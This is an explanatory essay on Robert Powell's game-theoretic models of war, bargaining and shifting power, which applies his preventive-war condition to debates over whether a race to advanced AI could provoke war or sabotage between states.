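# Robert Powell's "In the Shadow of Power" and the shifts of power that advanced AI may cause

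## The book and its models of bargaining, arming and alliances

Robert Powell (1956–2021) was a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied war with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. His second book, *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), asks what a state can do about a threat when no higher authority keeps the peace. The state can arm, by moving resources it already controls into its military (chapter 2), bargain to try to buy the threat off (chapter 3), or look for allies (chapter 5). Chapter 4 returns to bargaining and lets relative strength change over time. It contains Powell's best-known result, that two rational and fully informed states can still end up at war if power shifts between them fast enough. This result is why the book bears on arguments about advanced AI.

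In *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies* (1999), Powell defended formal models against the political scientist Stephen Walt, who had called formal work in the field unoriginal and too little concerned with testing. Powell compared mathematics to an "accounting standard" that lets other people see what an argument rests on. One of his examples was an argument by John Mearsheimer, a leading realist (realists explain world politics by the way states seek power and security without a world government). Mearsheimer had derived from five assumptions that states try to maximize their relative power, but conceded in a footnote that some realists disagree. Powell asked how they could disagree if the claim really followed. He granted that anyone could, in principle, do the same reasoning in ordinary words. In practice people mostly hadn't, and when he and others tried to formalize some of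 the field's standard claims, the claims turned out to be incomplete.

### Why war is a puzzle

The two sides in a war could have agreed to the same outcome in a treaty and kept what the fighting destroyed. Some deal should therefore be better for both than war.

Powell's model sets the total value of everything in dispute at 1. The distribution of power, p, is the probability that a given side would win if the two fought. The status quo, q, is the share that side holds before any bargaining or fighting. Each side also has a cost of fighting, measured in the same units as the disputed goods. If the winner takes everything, the expected value of war to a side is its probability of winning minus its cost of fighting.

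Now suppose the stronger side has p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, and war costs each side 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the stronger side. The weaker side wins with probability 0.3, so fighting is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to it, and it prefers any division that gives its opponent less than 0.8. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives the stronger side between 0.6 and 0.8 to war. These divisions make up the bargaining range, which the political scientist James Fearon called a "wedge" of possible deals (quoted in Powell 2006). The range is 0.2 wide, which is the sum of the two costs, and it stays that wide for any p that isn't near 0 or 1.

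The existing split of 0.5 lies outside the range, so something has to give.

### Bargaining with full information

Powell started from a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which two people take turns proposing how to divide a pie until one accepts. In *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996), he added the option of force. A state facing an offer can accept it, refuse it and make a counteroffer, or attack. Each side keeps its status quo share while the talks continue, but an attack ends them for good.

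A state is dissatisfied if it expects more from fighting, after its costs, than it has under the status quo. In the example, the stronger side is dissatisfied because it expects 0.6 from war and holds 0.5. The weaker side also holds 0.5 but expects 0.2 from war, so it is satisfied. Two states can't both be dissatisfied if they agree about p and neither likes gambling for its own sake, because their war payoffs add up to less than 1 while their status quo shares add up to 1.

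If each side knows the other's cost of fighting, the weaker side offers 0.6 and the stronger side accepts. A smaller offer would bring an attack, and a larger one would give away more territory than necessary. The weaker side keeps 0.4, twice what it could expect from war. When neither side is dissatisfied, neither can credibly threaten to attack, and the status quo holds. So with full information and fixed power, there is no war at any value of p, and buying off a dissatisfied state always works despite its bad reputation.

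### What private information changes

Suppose only the stronger side knows how much a war would hurt it. If the harm is 0.05, it will settle for 0.65, and if the harm is 0.15, it will settle for 0.55. The weaker side can't find out which by asking, because a state facing the larger harm has an incentive to claim the smaller one.

The weaker side can offer 0.65, which guarantees peace and leaves it 0.35, or it can offer 0.55. If the opponent's cost of fighting is high, the opponent accepts the smaller offer and the weaker side keeps 0.45. If the cost is low, the opponent attacks and the weaker side can expect only 0.2. If h is the probability that the cost is high, the smaller offer is worth 0.45h + 0.2(1 − h), which exceeds 0.35 when h is above 0.6. A state that thinks a high cost is 70% likely will make the smaller offer and run a 30% risk of war.

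The weaker side accepts some risk of war to get a better deal, so war sometimes breaks out without either side having made a mistake. This happens even though the two sides agree about who would probably win. Powell used this point against the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who had traced war to uncertainty about relative strength. Such uncertainty may well cause wars, but war in the model doesn't require it.

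Powell proved that the satisfied state's first offer works like an ultimatum, which the dissatisfied state either accepts or answers by attacking. The satisfied state never offers more than it needs to keep the toughest opponent it believes it may face from attacking. If that opponent holds out, the best it can get is a deal exactly as good as war, after more time under a status quo that it likes less than war, so it does better to attack at once. Only a state that would never fight has any reason to haggle, and haggling would reveal that it won't fight. Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) object that this pattern comes from a bargaining structure that gives the satisfied state all the leverage. In a different structure, a tough state might show its toughness by waiting, which could change how often uncertainty should lead to war.

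### Power and the division of benefits

Scholars had argued for decades about which distribution of power is safest. The balance-of-power school, which includes Hans Morgenthau and Mearsheimer, held that an even distribution restrains every state's demands. The preponderance-of-power school, which includes A. F. K. Organski and Blainey, replied that a much stronger state gets its way without fighting and a much weaker one would be foolish to resist. Powell pointed out that both effects are real and work in opposite directions, since a weakening state becomes more willing to accept any given demand, but its opponent also demands more.

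To see which effect is larger, Powell worked through a case where both states are risk neutral (they care only about the average payoff) and each thinks the other's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If g is the gap between p and q, the probability of war is g − g² when g is at most one half, and one quarter when g is larger.

The formula averages the risk of war over the satisfied state's possible costs. If its cost is below 1 − 2g, it concedes nothing and faces an attack with probability g. If its cost c is higher, it concedes enough to reduce the risk to (1 − c)/2. With an even status quo, the average risk of war is zero at p = 0.5, 9% at p = 0.6, 16% at p = 0.7 and 24% at p = 0.9.

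In Powell's model, war is most likely when the division of benefits is far from the division of power. A state that would win a war 70% of the time and already holds 70% of the territory has no reason to fight. If its chance of winning were only 50%, the risk of war would rise to 16%, because its neighbor would be dissatisfied with its 30% share. The balance-of-power school is right only when the status quo is even, and the preponderance school's prediction is nearly the opposite of the model's.

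The ceiling of one quarter comes from the assumed range of costs. The claim that the risk of war is lowest where power matches benefits is much more robust. Powell showed that it holds for any beliefs about costs, as long as the states are risk neutral or risk averse. But this result depends on what happens when talks fail. Fearon had studied a state that seizes something and leaves its rival to decide whether to fight over it, and in that setting the distribution of power made no difference to the probability of war. In Powell's game, no state can seize something without starting the war itself.

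Some statistical studies found even distributions of power safer, others found them more dangerous, and one found them safer in the nineteenth century but more dangerous in the twentieth. Powell suggested that the results conflict because hardly any of these studies had controlled for the status quo distribution of benefits, which is probably correlated with the distribution of power. It's a good suggestion, though he admitted that he had no way to measure how much a state values what it already has.

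Chapter 3 of the book grew out of this work. It shares its title with a more technical article, Powell's *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (1996), and Leventoglu and Tarar treat the two articles and the book as one model. But the two articles define dissatisfaction differently. In the technical one, a side is dissatisfied if it prefers an imposed settlement to what it would get from bargaining with no option of force. The definitions agree for territory that the two sides already divide between them, because bargaining without force would leave the border where it is. They differ when a deal would create new benefits to share. The *World Politics* article fixes the distribution of power and gives no advantage to the side that attacks, but Powell let the distribution of power change in chapter 4 of the book. Elsewhere in the book, he traced the effects of changes in the offense-defense balance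 and in the cost of fighting.

### Arming

The discussion so far has taken p as given. In chapter 2, it depends on how much states spend on their militaries. Powell first worked on this problem in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993), where two states repeatedly divide their limited resources between the military and things they value for their own sake, and decide whether to attack. Powell found conditions that guarantee an equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither state gains by changing its strategy alone) in which neither state attacks. Among the peaceful equilibria, one gives both states more than any other.

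Arms keep the peace only if each side has enough that the other prefers the status quo to attacking. But paying for them also makes peace less valuable. In an invented example, two equal states each have an income of 100 a year and spend 30 of it on defense, so peace is worth 70 a year to each. The winner of a war would collect both incomes, 200 a year, and have no rival left to arm against. At even odds, war is therefore worth an average of 100 a year to each state, before subtracting the cost of fighting. Peace holds only if that cost is equivalent to at least 30 a year for each side. If a state spends much less on arms, its rival may be able to build up and attack with good odds, but spending much more makes war start to look like a way out of the expense.

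The cost of deterrence depends partly on whether attackers have an advantage. Powell defined the offense-defense balance as the difference between a state's expected payoff if it attacks and its expected payoff if its opponent attacks first. If the state wins 60% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, the balance is 0.2, even if war becomes more destructive for both sides. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argues that a larger advantage for attackers is not always worse, using a model in which two states choose their arms and whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defense has a large advantage, because deterrence then requires little spending. They do worst when the balance is between the extremes, where deterrence requires heavy spending and the wars that still happen are larger and longer.

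Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2019) found that states in a one-period model can keep the peace without arming, depending on how destructive war is, how secure each side's output is and how resources are initially divided. Transferring resources in advance can make this peace more likely, but in some cases war remains the model's only stable outcome.

### Choosing sides

Chapter 5 adds a third state. When one state attacks another, the third can wait, join the defender or join the attacker. Schweller (1994) observed in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that most scholars believed states balance against a growing power, which here means joining the defender, whereas statesmen have tended to fear that small states will side with the winner. Walt, in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, criticized both camps for looking only at raw capabilities and argued that states balance against whichever state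 most threatens them.

An example with invented numbers (not Powell's) illustrates how the third state's choices compare. Suppose the attacker has strength 5, the defender 3 and the third state 2. A coalition's probability of winning equals its share of the total strength, and the victors split everything in proportion to their own strengths. If the third state joins the attacker, they win 70% of the time and it takes two sevenths, for an average share of 0.2. If it joins the defender, they win half the time and it takes two fifths, which also averages 0.2. If it waits and the winner absorbs the loser, it faces a strength of 8 with its own 2, which again gives 0.2. The options differ only in the losses from fighting, so waiting is best.

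Now suppose that forces fighting together are worth more than their sum, so that the odds of winning depend on the square of each side's strength. Joining the attacker brings 0.24, joining the defender 0.2, and waiting about 0.06, since a lone state of strength 2 has little chance against 8. The third state should join the attacker. If the attacker and defender swapped strengths, it should join the defender, because it does better on the stronger side. In this example, joining the weaker defender makes sense only if the third state doesn't trust the attacker to share the spoils. A proportional split with the attacker would give it about 29% of them, but if it expected less than about 24%, it would do better with the defender.

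The familiar claim that states balance depends on assumptions like these about how forces combine and what the victors do next. It doesn't follow from states' desire to survive and lack of a protector alone. Powell judged the claim "at best very fragile" and said that it often fails. He returned to the problem in *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition*, where the third party cares both about which side wins and about being on the winning side. He found strong pressures that make alignments hard to predict and coalitions unstable. How often real states have balanced is a question for historians, but these results imply that a threatened state shouldn't count on being rescued.

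### Is war a lottery?

Powell's bargaining model treats war as a single random draw in which one side attacks, both suffer losses, and the winner takes everything. Wagner (2000) argues in *Bargaining and War* that this is a serious mistake, because nearly all wars end when the two sides agree to stop while both can still fight. In his view, fighting is therefore part of the bargaining, and a theory that puts the whole decision before the fighting starts will mislead.

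The study notes archived as Wikisum's *Wagner* quote more of the argument, which is a dilemma. If the lottery stands for a fight to the finish, it has little to do with historical wars. If it stands for what each side expects from the whole process, including the eventual peace talks, it is empty, because nobody has said where those expectations come from. Wagner named Powell's 1996 article among the models that assume bargaining stops when war starts.

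Powell had already noted that he assumed total victory or defeat for convenience, and that a war could end in any division of the territory without changing the analysis much. This answers the objection that war in the model is all or nothing, but not the objection that bargaining stops once a state attacks.

The second horn of the dilemma is also weaker than it looks. A state deciding whether to start a war has to compare the offer it has with what it expects from fighting. Powell's model needs only that comparison, however the state formed its expectation. The model can't explain why some wars last longer than others, but that is outside the scope of chapter 3. Other researchers, and later Powell, built models in which bargaining continues during the war. In Wagner's own account, too, there would be no war under full information, because the threatened state could always concede enough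 to prevent it.

The lottery leaves out what states learn about their opponents by fighting. A state can fight for a few weeks, find that its opponent is tougher than it thought, and settle. That is a much smaller gamble than the one Powell's states face, and states that know they can stop early may be more willing to start fighting.

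## How a fast shift in power can cause war

In chapter 3 of Powell's book, power is fixed, and two fully informed states never fight. In chapter 4, the rising side becomes more likely to win a war as time passes, and the declining side becomes less likely to win. Although both know exactly how fast power is shifting, the declining side can still start a preventive war to avoid facing a stronger opponent later.

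### The condition for war

*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) states the model most simply and assumes that both sides are risk neutral. In each period the declining side either attacks or proposes a division of the territory. The rising side can accept the proposal, refuse it or attack. If it accepts, the new division becomes the status quo for the next period. If it refuses, the old division lasts another period. War is the same winner-take-all lottery as in chapter 3. The rising side's chance of winning starts at p, grows by Δ each period for a known number of periods, and then stays constant.

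The territory yields benefits worth 1 in every period. The two sides can agree on how to divide the current period's benefits, but they can't commit to how they will divide later ones. Each side values a benefit in the next period at δ times the same benefit now, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, the whole stream of benefits is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today.

If the declining side attacks now, it wins with probability 1 − p, and the war costs it d in every period. Attacking is therefore worth

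(1 − p − d)/(1 − δ).

The best that peace could give it today is everything, which is worth 1. But from the next period on, the rising side could get (p + Δ − r)/(1 − δ) by attacking, where r is its own cost of fighting, and it won't settle for less. The declining side can have only what remains, so peace is worth at most

1 + δ[1/(1 − δ) − (p + Δ − r)/(1 − δ)].

War beats even this best case if

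δΔ > (1 − δ)p + d + δr.

When the condition holds, war is certain. If both sides are very patient (δ is close to 1), the condition reduces to Δ > d + r, so it holds only if power shifts in one period by more than the width of the bargaining range.

Suppose δ is 0.9, p is 0.3 and both costs are 0.1. The right-hand side is then 0.22, so Δ must exceed about 0.24. A jump in the rising side's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.6 meets the condition. If the declining side attacks now, it gets 0.6 a period, or 6 in all. If it waits, its opponent will be able to get 0.5 a period by fighting, which is worth 4.5 today. The whole stream is worth 10, so the declining side can get at most 5.5 from peace.

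Both sides would do better under a permanent 70–30 division than by fighting this war. The division would give the declining side 7 and the rising side 3, whereas the war leaves them with 6 and 2. But after the jump the rising side could get 0.5 a period by fighting, so it would no longer accept 0.3. It would willingly promise today not to ask for more, but the declining side would have no reason to believe it. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to war but at least one would later have reason to break the deal.

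The rising side can't compensate the declining side in advance either. Peace from the next period on is worth at most 4.5 to the declining side, so it would need another 1.5 today to match the 6 it expects from war. But today's benefits are worth only 1. A loan could close the gap, and Powell mentions capital markets and foreign aid as ways to ease the problem in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*.

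If the same rise takes ten periods, Δ is 0.03, which is far too small to cause war. The declining side could get as much as 7.9 from peace, and it does better to concede territory gradually as its position worsens than to fight.

In the best case above, the declining side can take everything today. In the fuller version of the model, the rising side can keep its existing share, q, by refusing an offer, so (1 − δ)p in the condition becomes (1 − δ)(p − q). If the rising side already holds 0.3, the required jump falls from 0.24 to about 0.21.

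### How long is a period?

A jump of 0.3 within a year meets the condition if each period is a year. If the only change is that the same two states bargain every month, Δ falls to 0.025 while the required shift is still about 0.20, so the condition fails.

The two sides can still go to war when Powell's condition fails, because the condition is sufficient for war but not necessary. The rising side can wait out the twelve months and then attack, which is still worth 4.5 in the annual units used above. So peace still can't give the declining side more than 5.5, while war gives it 6.

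The same reasoning works for any number of periods, n, over which power keeps shifting. The rising side can always wait n periods and then fight, so lasting peace is impossible if, for some n,

δⁿ(p + nΔ − r) > p + d.

With n = 1 this is Powell's condition. When the rise is spread over ten periods, the right-hand side is 0.4. If δ is 0.9, the left-hand side never gets above about 0.21. If δ is 0.99, it reaches 0.45 at the tenth period, so the slow rise leads to war even though each step is only 0.03. How fast a shift must be to cause war therefore depends on how much the declining side cares about the distant future. Colin Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) similarly argues that slow shifts can cause preventive war if they last long enough.

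### Coups, secessions and first strikes

Powell extended the result to any two-sided contest in which each side can use some costly form of power to lock in a share of a stream of benefits. Let B be the value of the whole stream, M_D what the declining side can guarantee itself now whatever its opponent does, and M_R the same for the rising side. Let M_R′ be what the rising side expects to be able to guarantee itself next period. Bargaining must fail if

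M_D + δM_R′ > B.

In the example this is 6 + 4.5 > 10, so the two sides' claims add up to more than there is to divide. Subtracting M_R and M_D from both sides gives another form of the same condition:

δM_R′ − M_R > B − (M_D + M_R).

The left-hand side is the shift in power and the right-hand side is the surplus that peace saves. In the example the shift is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, and the surplus is 10 − 8 = 2.

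Powell found this structure in several models that other researchers had built for different purposes. In Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of coups, a poor majority governs and a recession gives the rich less to lose by overthrowing it. The poor would like to promise years of low taxes, but once the economy recovers, the threat of a coup will vanish and they will have no reason to keep the promise, so the rich stage a coup during the recession. Rebels in James Fearon's model of secessionist wars fight while the government is temporarily weak. In Rui de Figueiredo's model of bureaucracy, a party that seldom wins office uses its brief time there to protect its policies with procedures that its rivals can't easily undo.

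The condition cannot hold in a game that stays the same from round to round, because power never shifts. It can hold where one side gains by striking first, as Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). A state that chooses to talk gives its opponent a chance to strike first, which shifts power toward the opponent just as the opponent's growth would. Powell also treated disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a holy site, as commitment problems. Two states could draw lots for the site at the same odds as a war and avoid the losses of fighting, so the obstacle is that the loser might not honor the draw.

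Many models share one mechanism, which is good evidence that the mathematics is general but much weaker evidence about actual wars. As Powell said, the strength of the evidence about wars depends on how well each model represents its cases.

### When the declining side does not know what it faces

Most of chapter 4 is about a declining side that doesn't know its opponent's cost of fighting. War is then possible even when power shifts slowly.

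Suppose the rising side holds 0.4 of the territory, its cost of fighting is either 0.05 or 0.15, and any gain from waiting is small enough to ignore. It becomes dissatisfied once its chance of winning passes 0.45 if its cost is low, or 0.55 if its cost is high. Below 0.45 there is no danger. Between 0.45 and 0.55, the declining side faces the same trade-off as in chapter 3, but must face it again each period as its prospects in a war get worse.

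In Powell's model, the risk of war begins when the rising side becomes dissatisfied. He found nothing special about the time when a challenger catches up with the dominant state, which is around when Organski's theory of power transitions had expected the most danger. A challenger with very little territory can become dissatisfied long before parity, while one that already holds most of what it wants may overtake its rival and remain satisfied. If both sides foresee a large jump in power, the danger is greatest just before it happens, when the rising side is still weak and the declining side has a motive to attack.

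Powell's related article, *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (1996), considers a declining state in a position like Britain's in the 1930s. The declining state doesn't know whether the rising state's aims are limited. Concessions are better than war if they are, but if the aims are unlimited, it is better to fight, and to do so as early as possible. A declining state that stands firm early will be stronger if war comes, but it is also more likely to fight a war it could have avoided. Powell found that the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

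To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose fighting now is worth 0.6 to the declining state and fighting next year is worth 0.5. If the rival's aims are limited, a small concession will satisfy it and leave the declining state with 0.9. If its aims are unlimited, the concession only delays the war. Conceding is better as long as the chance of unlimited aims is below 75%. Each new demand is a reason to think unlimited aims are more likely, so a state can reasonably appease several times and then refuse. Appeasement that failed may still have been a reasonable choice when the state made it.

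In models where full information always leads to a deal, a state never faces an opponent it would rather fight than appease, however much it would have to concede. Powell thought this was a strange way to describe Britain's position once Germany had occupied Czechoslovakia, a few months after the Munich agreement. A commitment problem can make a state prefer fighting an opponent to appeasing it, and uncertainty can explain why the state takes time to recognize such an opponent. Powell conjectured that conflicts with opponents who can be satisfied end early, and that long wars are mostly between sides that can't reach a lasting deal.

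### Are real shifts fast enough?

Powell doubted that his result explained many wars between states. On page 133 of the book, he suggested that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause them, though he added that it is very hard to choose realistic numbers for such a simple model.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' combined income. The rising state starts with 30% of that income and grows by 7% a year, while its rival grows by 2%. After one year, the rising state's chance of winning is 31%, a shift of 0.01, compared with the 0.24 required in the earlier example. After ten years it is 41%. If δ is 0.95 a year, even the multi-period condition never holds. If δ is 0.99, it first holds after about thirty years. Slow growth can cause war in this model only if governments care a great deal about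 what happens decades later.

Powell later pointed out that a state whose economy is falling behind can also resist the shift by spending a larger share of its income on its military, so a large economic shock needn't cause a large military one. He conceded that the required shift "may seem substantively suspect." But economic growth is only one source of military power, and something else, such as advanced AI, might shift military power faster.

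The best statistical evidence that Powell cited comes from American state legislatures. De Figueiredo found support for the prediction that a party will give the governor a line-item veto if it usually holds the governorship but controls the legislature only briefly. The veto makes the party's policies harder to reverse. With Richard Vanden Bergh, he also found that Democrats were more likely to pass laws imposing procedures on state agencies when they expected to lose control. But a bare majority of seats gives a party a great deal of power at once only because of the legislature's rules. Armies have no equivalent rule, and Powell admitted that we can learn little from this evidence about places with weak institutions.

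His evidence on war itself was about how civil wars end. Fearon and David Laitin drew 30 cases at random from the 139 civil wars that had begun since 1945, and found that wars tended to end when foreign support for one side changed. Most of these changes seemed to come from outside the conflict. A foreign patron arriving or leaving could shift power quickly, so the finding fits the theory, but it doesn't show that anyone started a war because they foresaw such a shift.

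### Bargaining over power itself

In chapter 4, power shifts at a rate that neither side controls. But real states bargain over territory, bases and weapons, which affect who would win the next war. A state that gives up land may face a stronger enemy with further demands, so it seems natural to expect war.

In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) showed that a shift in power needn't cause war. In his model, one state proposes a division of territory in every period, and the other accepts it or fights. Each state's odds of winning a war depend on how much land it held in the previous period. If small transfers of land change the odds only slightly, the first state can always make a demand small enough that the other would rather grant it than fight. War then never occurs, even though the stronger state can't promise to stop making demands.

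Peace may still be terrible for the weaker state. If each extra piece of land adds more military advantage than the last, the larger state gradually takes the smaller one's territory until little or nothing is left. The smaller state doesn't fight because each concession is better for it than war. If each extra piece adds less advantage, the two states tend toward a stable and roughly equal division.

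The sides can keep the peace by making each shift in power as small as they need to, but war returns if they can't. Fearon's example is strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, where giving up a small area greatly reduces a state's chance of defending the rest. A sufficiently patient state would rather fight than give up such ground to a dissatisfied rival. The same can happen when a dispute allows only a limited set of settlements, because even the smallest possible concession then has lasting military consequences.

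Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, went further and let states bargain over military resources separately from the territory they want. A rising state can then hand over or scrap enough of its capabilities that it can't exploit its position later. In this model war never occurs under full information, however large the shift would otherwise have been. So a fast shift in power isn't enough to explain war, and one also has to explain why the two sides couldn't negotiate the shift away.

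Chadefaux gives historical examples. Choiseul, an eighteenth-century French foreign minister, kept the French navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States agreed to limit a fleet that was on course to overtake the Royal Navy, and scrapped ships it had already built. The European Coal and Steel Community put French and German heavy industry under a common authority. These examples show that states do bargain over power, but not that war would otherwise have followed. The evidence for that is especially weak for Britain and the United States in the 1920s. But if states quietly hold back from build-ups that would alarm their rivals, as Chadefaux suggests, many successes will leave no treaty.

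He also describes several ways such bargains can fail. States can't hand over knowledge or experience as they can ships. Acquiring a first nuclear weapon is hard to divide into smaller steps. A country may refuse to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbors, and if growth continues, scrapping some weapons only delays the shift in power. Unequal patience can also cause war when land is a source of power. A declining state that cares about the future will want a lot of land now, to protect its later position, but a rising state that cares mainly about the present won't give it up. Fearon's peaceful result assumed that both states valued the future equally.

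The last difficulty is one that I think matters most in practice: a state that scraps its weapons may be able to rebuild them.

 The agreement then holds only if its rival can see the rebuilding in time to respond.

### When the rising side chooses whether to arm

Economic growth gives a state the means to build a larger military, but its government still has to decide to build one. Suppose the jump from 0.3 to 0.6 happens only if the rising side, which now holds 0.3 of the territory, launches an arms program. If the declining side can see the program before the weapons are ready, it will attack, and the rising side will get 0.2 a period instead of 0.3. The threat of preventive war therefore deters the rising side from arming, and the shift that would have caused the war never happens.

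Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro developed this argument in *Known Unknowns* (2014), where the danger comes from arming that a rival can't observe reliably. Suppose the declining side in the example doesn't know whether its rival has a secret arms program. If it waits and there is no program, it keeps 0.7 a period. If there is one, it gets 0.7 now and 0.5 afterwards, an average of 0.52 after discounting. Attacking is worth 0.6, so it should attack if it thinks the chance of a secret program is above about 56%. It may therefore attack a state that wasn't arming.

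The timing of discovery matters as much as secrecy. If the declining side discovers the program only after the weapons work, war is worth just 0.3 to it, so it does better to concede half the territory. A rising side that expects to be discovered that late has a strong incentive to arm.

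## Whether advanced AI could provoke preventive war between states

Powell doubted that economic growth shifts military power fast enough to cause many wars. Several writers on AI think that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might shift it that fast. The first state to build superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. That state could promise beforehand to leave the others alone, but once it had the advantage, nobody could punish it for breaking its promise. A rival that expects this has a reason to attack while it still can.

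Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, develop the argument for the case where the United States develops advanced AI first. They write that its adversaries would most fear "trampling," their term for the United States using its advantage to threaten other countries' survival. They don't assume that a decisive advantage is technically possible, since a government that merely believes it is may be tempted to fight.

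Patell and Guest cite Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* and several of Fearon's articles for the theory, but not *In the Shadow of Power*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" for a different danger, that two sides might go to war because both expect to win. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the political scientist Dale Copeland for their claim that states have fought to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest build their own formal games but don't ask how large a shift in power would have to be to cause war, a question that Powell's condition for war roughly answers.

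### What a war would cost

In Powell's model, a nuclear war can be too costly for the declining state to start, however much stronger its rival is about to become. The declining state attacks only if δΔ > (1 − δ)p + d + δr, where p is the rising state's chance of winning a war today, Δ is the increase in that chance, and d and r are the two sides' costs of war. If the state close to superintelligence has a 30% chance of winning today (p = 0.3), δ is 0.9, and a nuclear war costs each side 0.6 a year, the right-hand side is 1.17. Δ would then have to exceed 1.3, but it can't exceed 0.7. Even if the rising state were certain to win next year, fighting would bring it only 0.4 a year, so it would settle for that and leave the declining state 0.6. Attacking today would bring the declining state only 0.1 a year.

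If each side would lose only 0.05 in a war, a shift in power of about 0.14 is enough to provoke preventive war. These numbers are only illustrations, but they may help explain why so much of the debate is about kinds of attack that would bring smaller losses.

Nuclear weapons offer less assurance against preventive war than they appear to, for two reasons. The model measures the costs of war as a share of what is in dispute, so the same destruction counts for less when a country's survival is at stake. Patell and Guest think a threatened government might accept a risk of nuclear war for this reason. The calculation also assumes that the rising side's cost of fighting stays the same, but a decisive strategic advantage would reduce it.

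Suppose war costs each side 0.5 today. If superintelligence makes the rising side certain to win next year but leaves its costs unchanged, the rising side will settle for half. Peace is then worth up to 5.5 to the declining side, compared with 2 from attacking. If superintelligence also lets the rising side fight at no cost, the rising side can demand everything from next year on. Peace is then worth at most 1 to the declining side, which should attack because attacking is still worth 2.

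The risk of preventive war therefore depends heavily on whether superintelligence could protect its owner from nuclear retaliation. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that it couldn't. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its weapons in one strike, or stop any that survived, without having tested the plan under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Fearon concludes that even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

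Rendall and colleagues say that people speculating about what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a reason to be less sure of Fearon's conclusion, but it is not evidence that a disarming strike would work.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage is much less destructive than nuclear war. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They called the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under their proposal, if a state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals disable the project by covertly degrading the training of its models or physically damaging its infrastructure. Since every state expects this response, none should try. Mazarr (2026) describes and criticizes the proposal in *Promoting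 Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

Sabotage fits Powell's model imperfectly, because an attack in the model ends the contest. After sabotage, both states survive and the victim can rebuild, so the attacker gains time but may soon have to attack again.

In the earlier example, the rising side's chance of winning will jump from 0.3 to 0.6, and war costs each side 0.1. War is worth 6 to the declining side, which now holds 0.7 of the territory. Suppose that side can instead use sabotage to delay the jump by a year, as often as it likes, at a cost of 0.02 each time. Sabotage is worth 6.8 if it always works, but war is the better choice if sabotage fails in more than about 9% of years.

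The attacker's losses from a strike also stay small only if the victim doesn't escalate. Suppose the attacker loses 0.05 from the strike itself, but the strike has a 10% chance of starting a war in which the attacker loses 0.6. The risk of escalation more than doubles the attacker's expected loss.

Mazarr, of the research organization RAND, doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for striking. A state might also hope to reach superintelligence before anyone attacked and use it to prevent the attack. Under the arrangement, each side would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough, and a misreading could start a war.

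Mazarr also objects to the comparison with the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, while the sabotage proposal depends on both sides being ready to strike first. He proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI programs, watch each other closely, stay roughly level in AI and make their societies harder to damage. He admits that they trust each other too little for the promises alone to solve the problem. The most important part of his plan is resilience, which doesn't require trust. A strike on dispersed and hardened data centers achieves less, whatever the attacker believes about AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise favor resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down.

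### When a state would attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) offers a framework for judging when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would lead to a preventive attack. AGI here means AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a wide range of tasks. The framework's four variables are the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well different preventive strategies would work, what a state would lose by using them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

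The first and third variables correspond to Δ and d in Powell's condition. The second has no counterpart there, because an attack in his model always settles the dispute. The fourth covers the expectation that a stronger rival will demand more, which is built into Powell's model.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the study's finding that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater still if they expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first state. According to the study, however, war is unlikely in absolute terms. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also concludes that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

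A state that already has AGI and expects others to catch up is also a declining side, so it may have reason to strike, although the usual argument is about a laggard striking the leader. Its advantage is as large as it will ever be, and AGI may have made an attack easier. A laggard would have to act while its opponent was still only close to AGI, and would have weaker tools and less certainty about what it was preventing.

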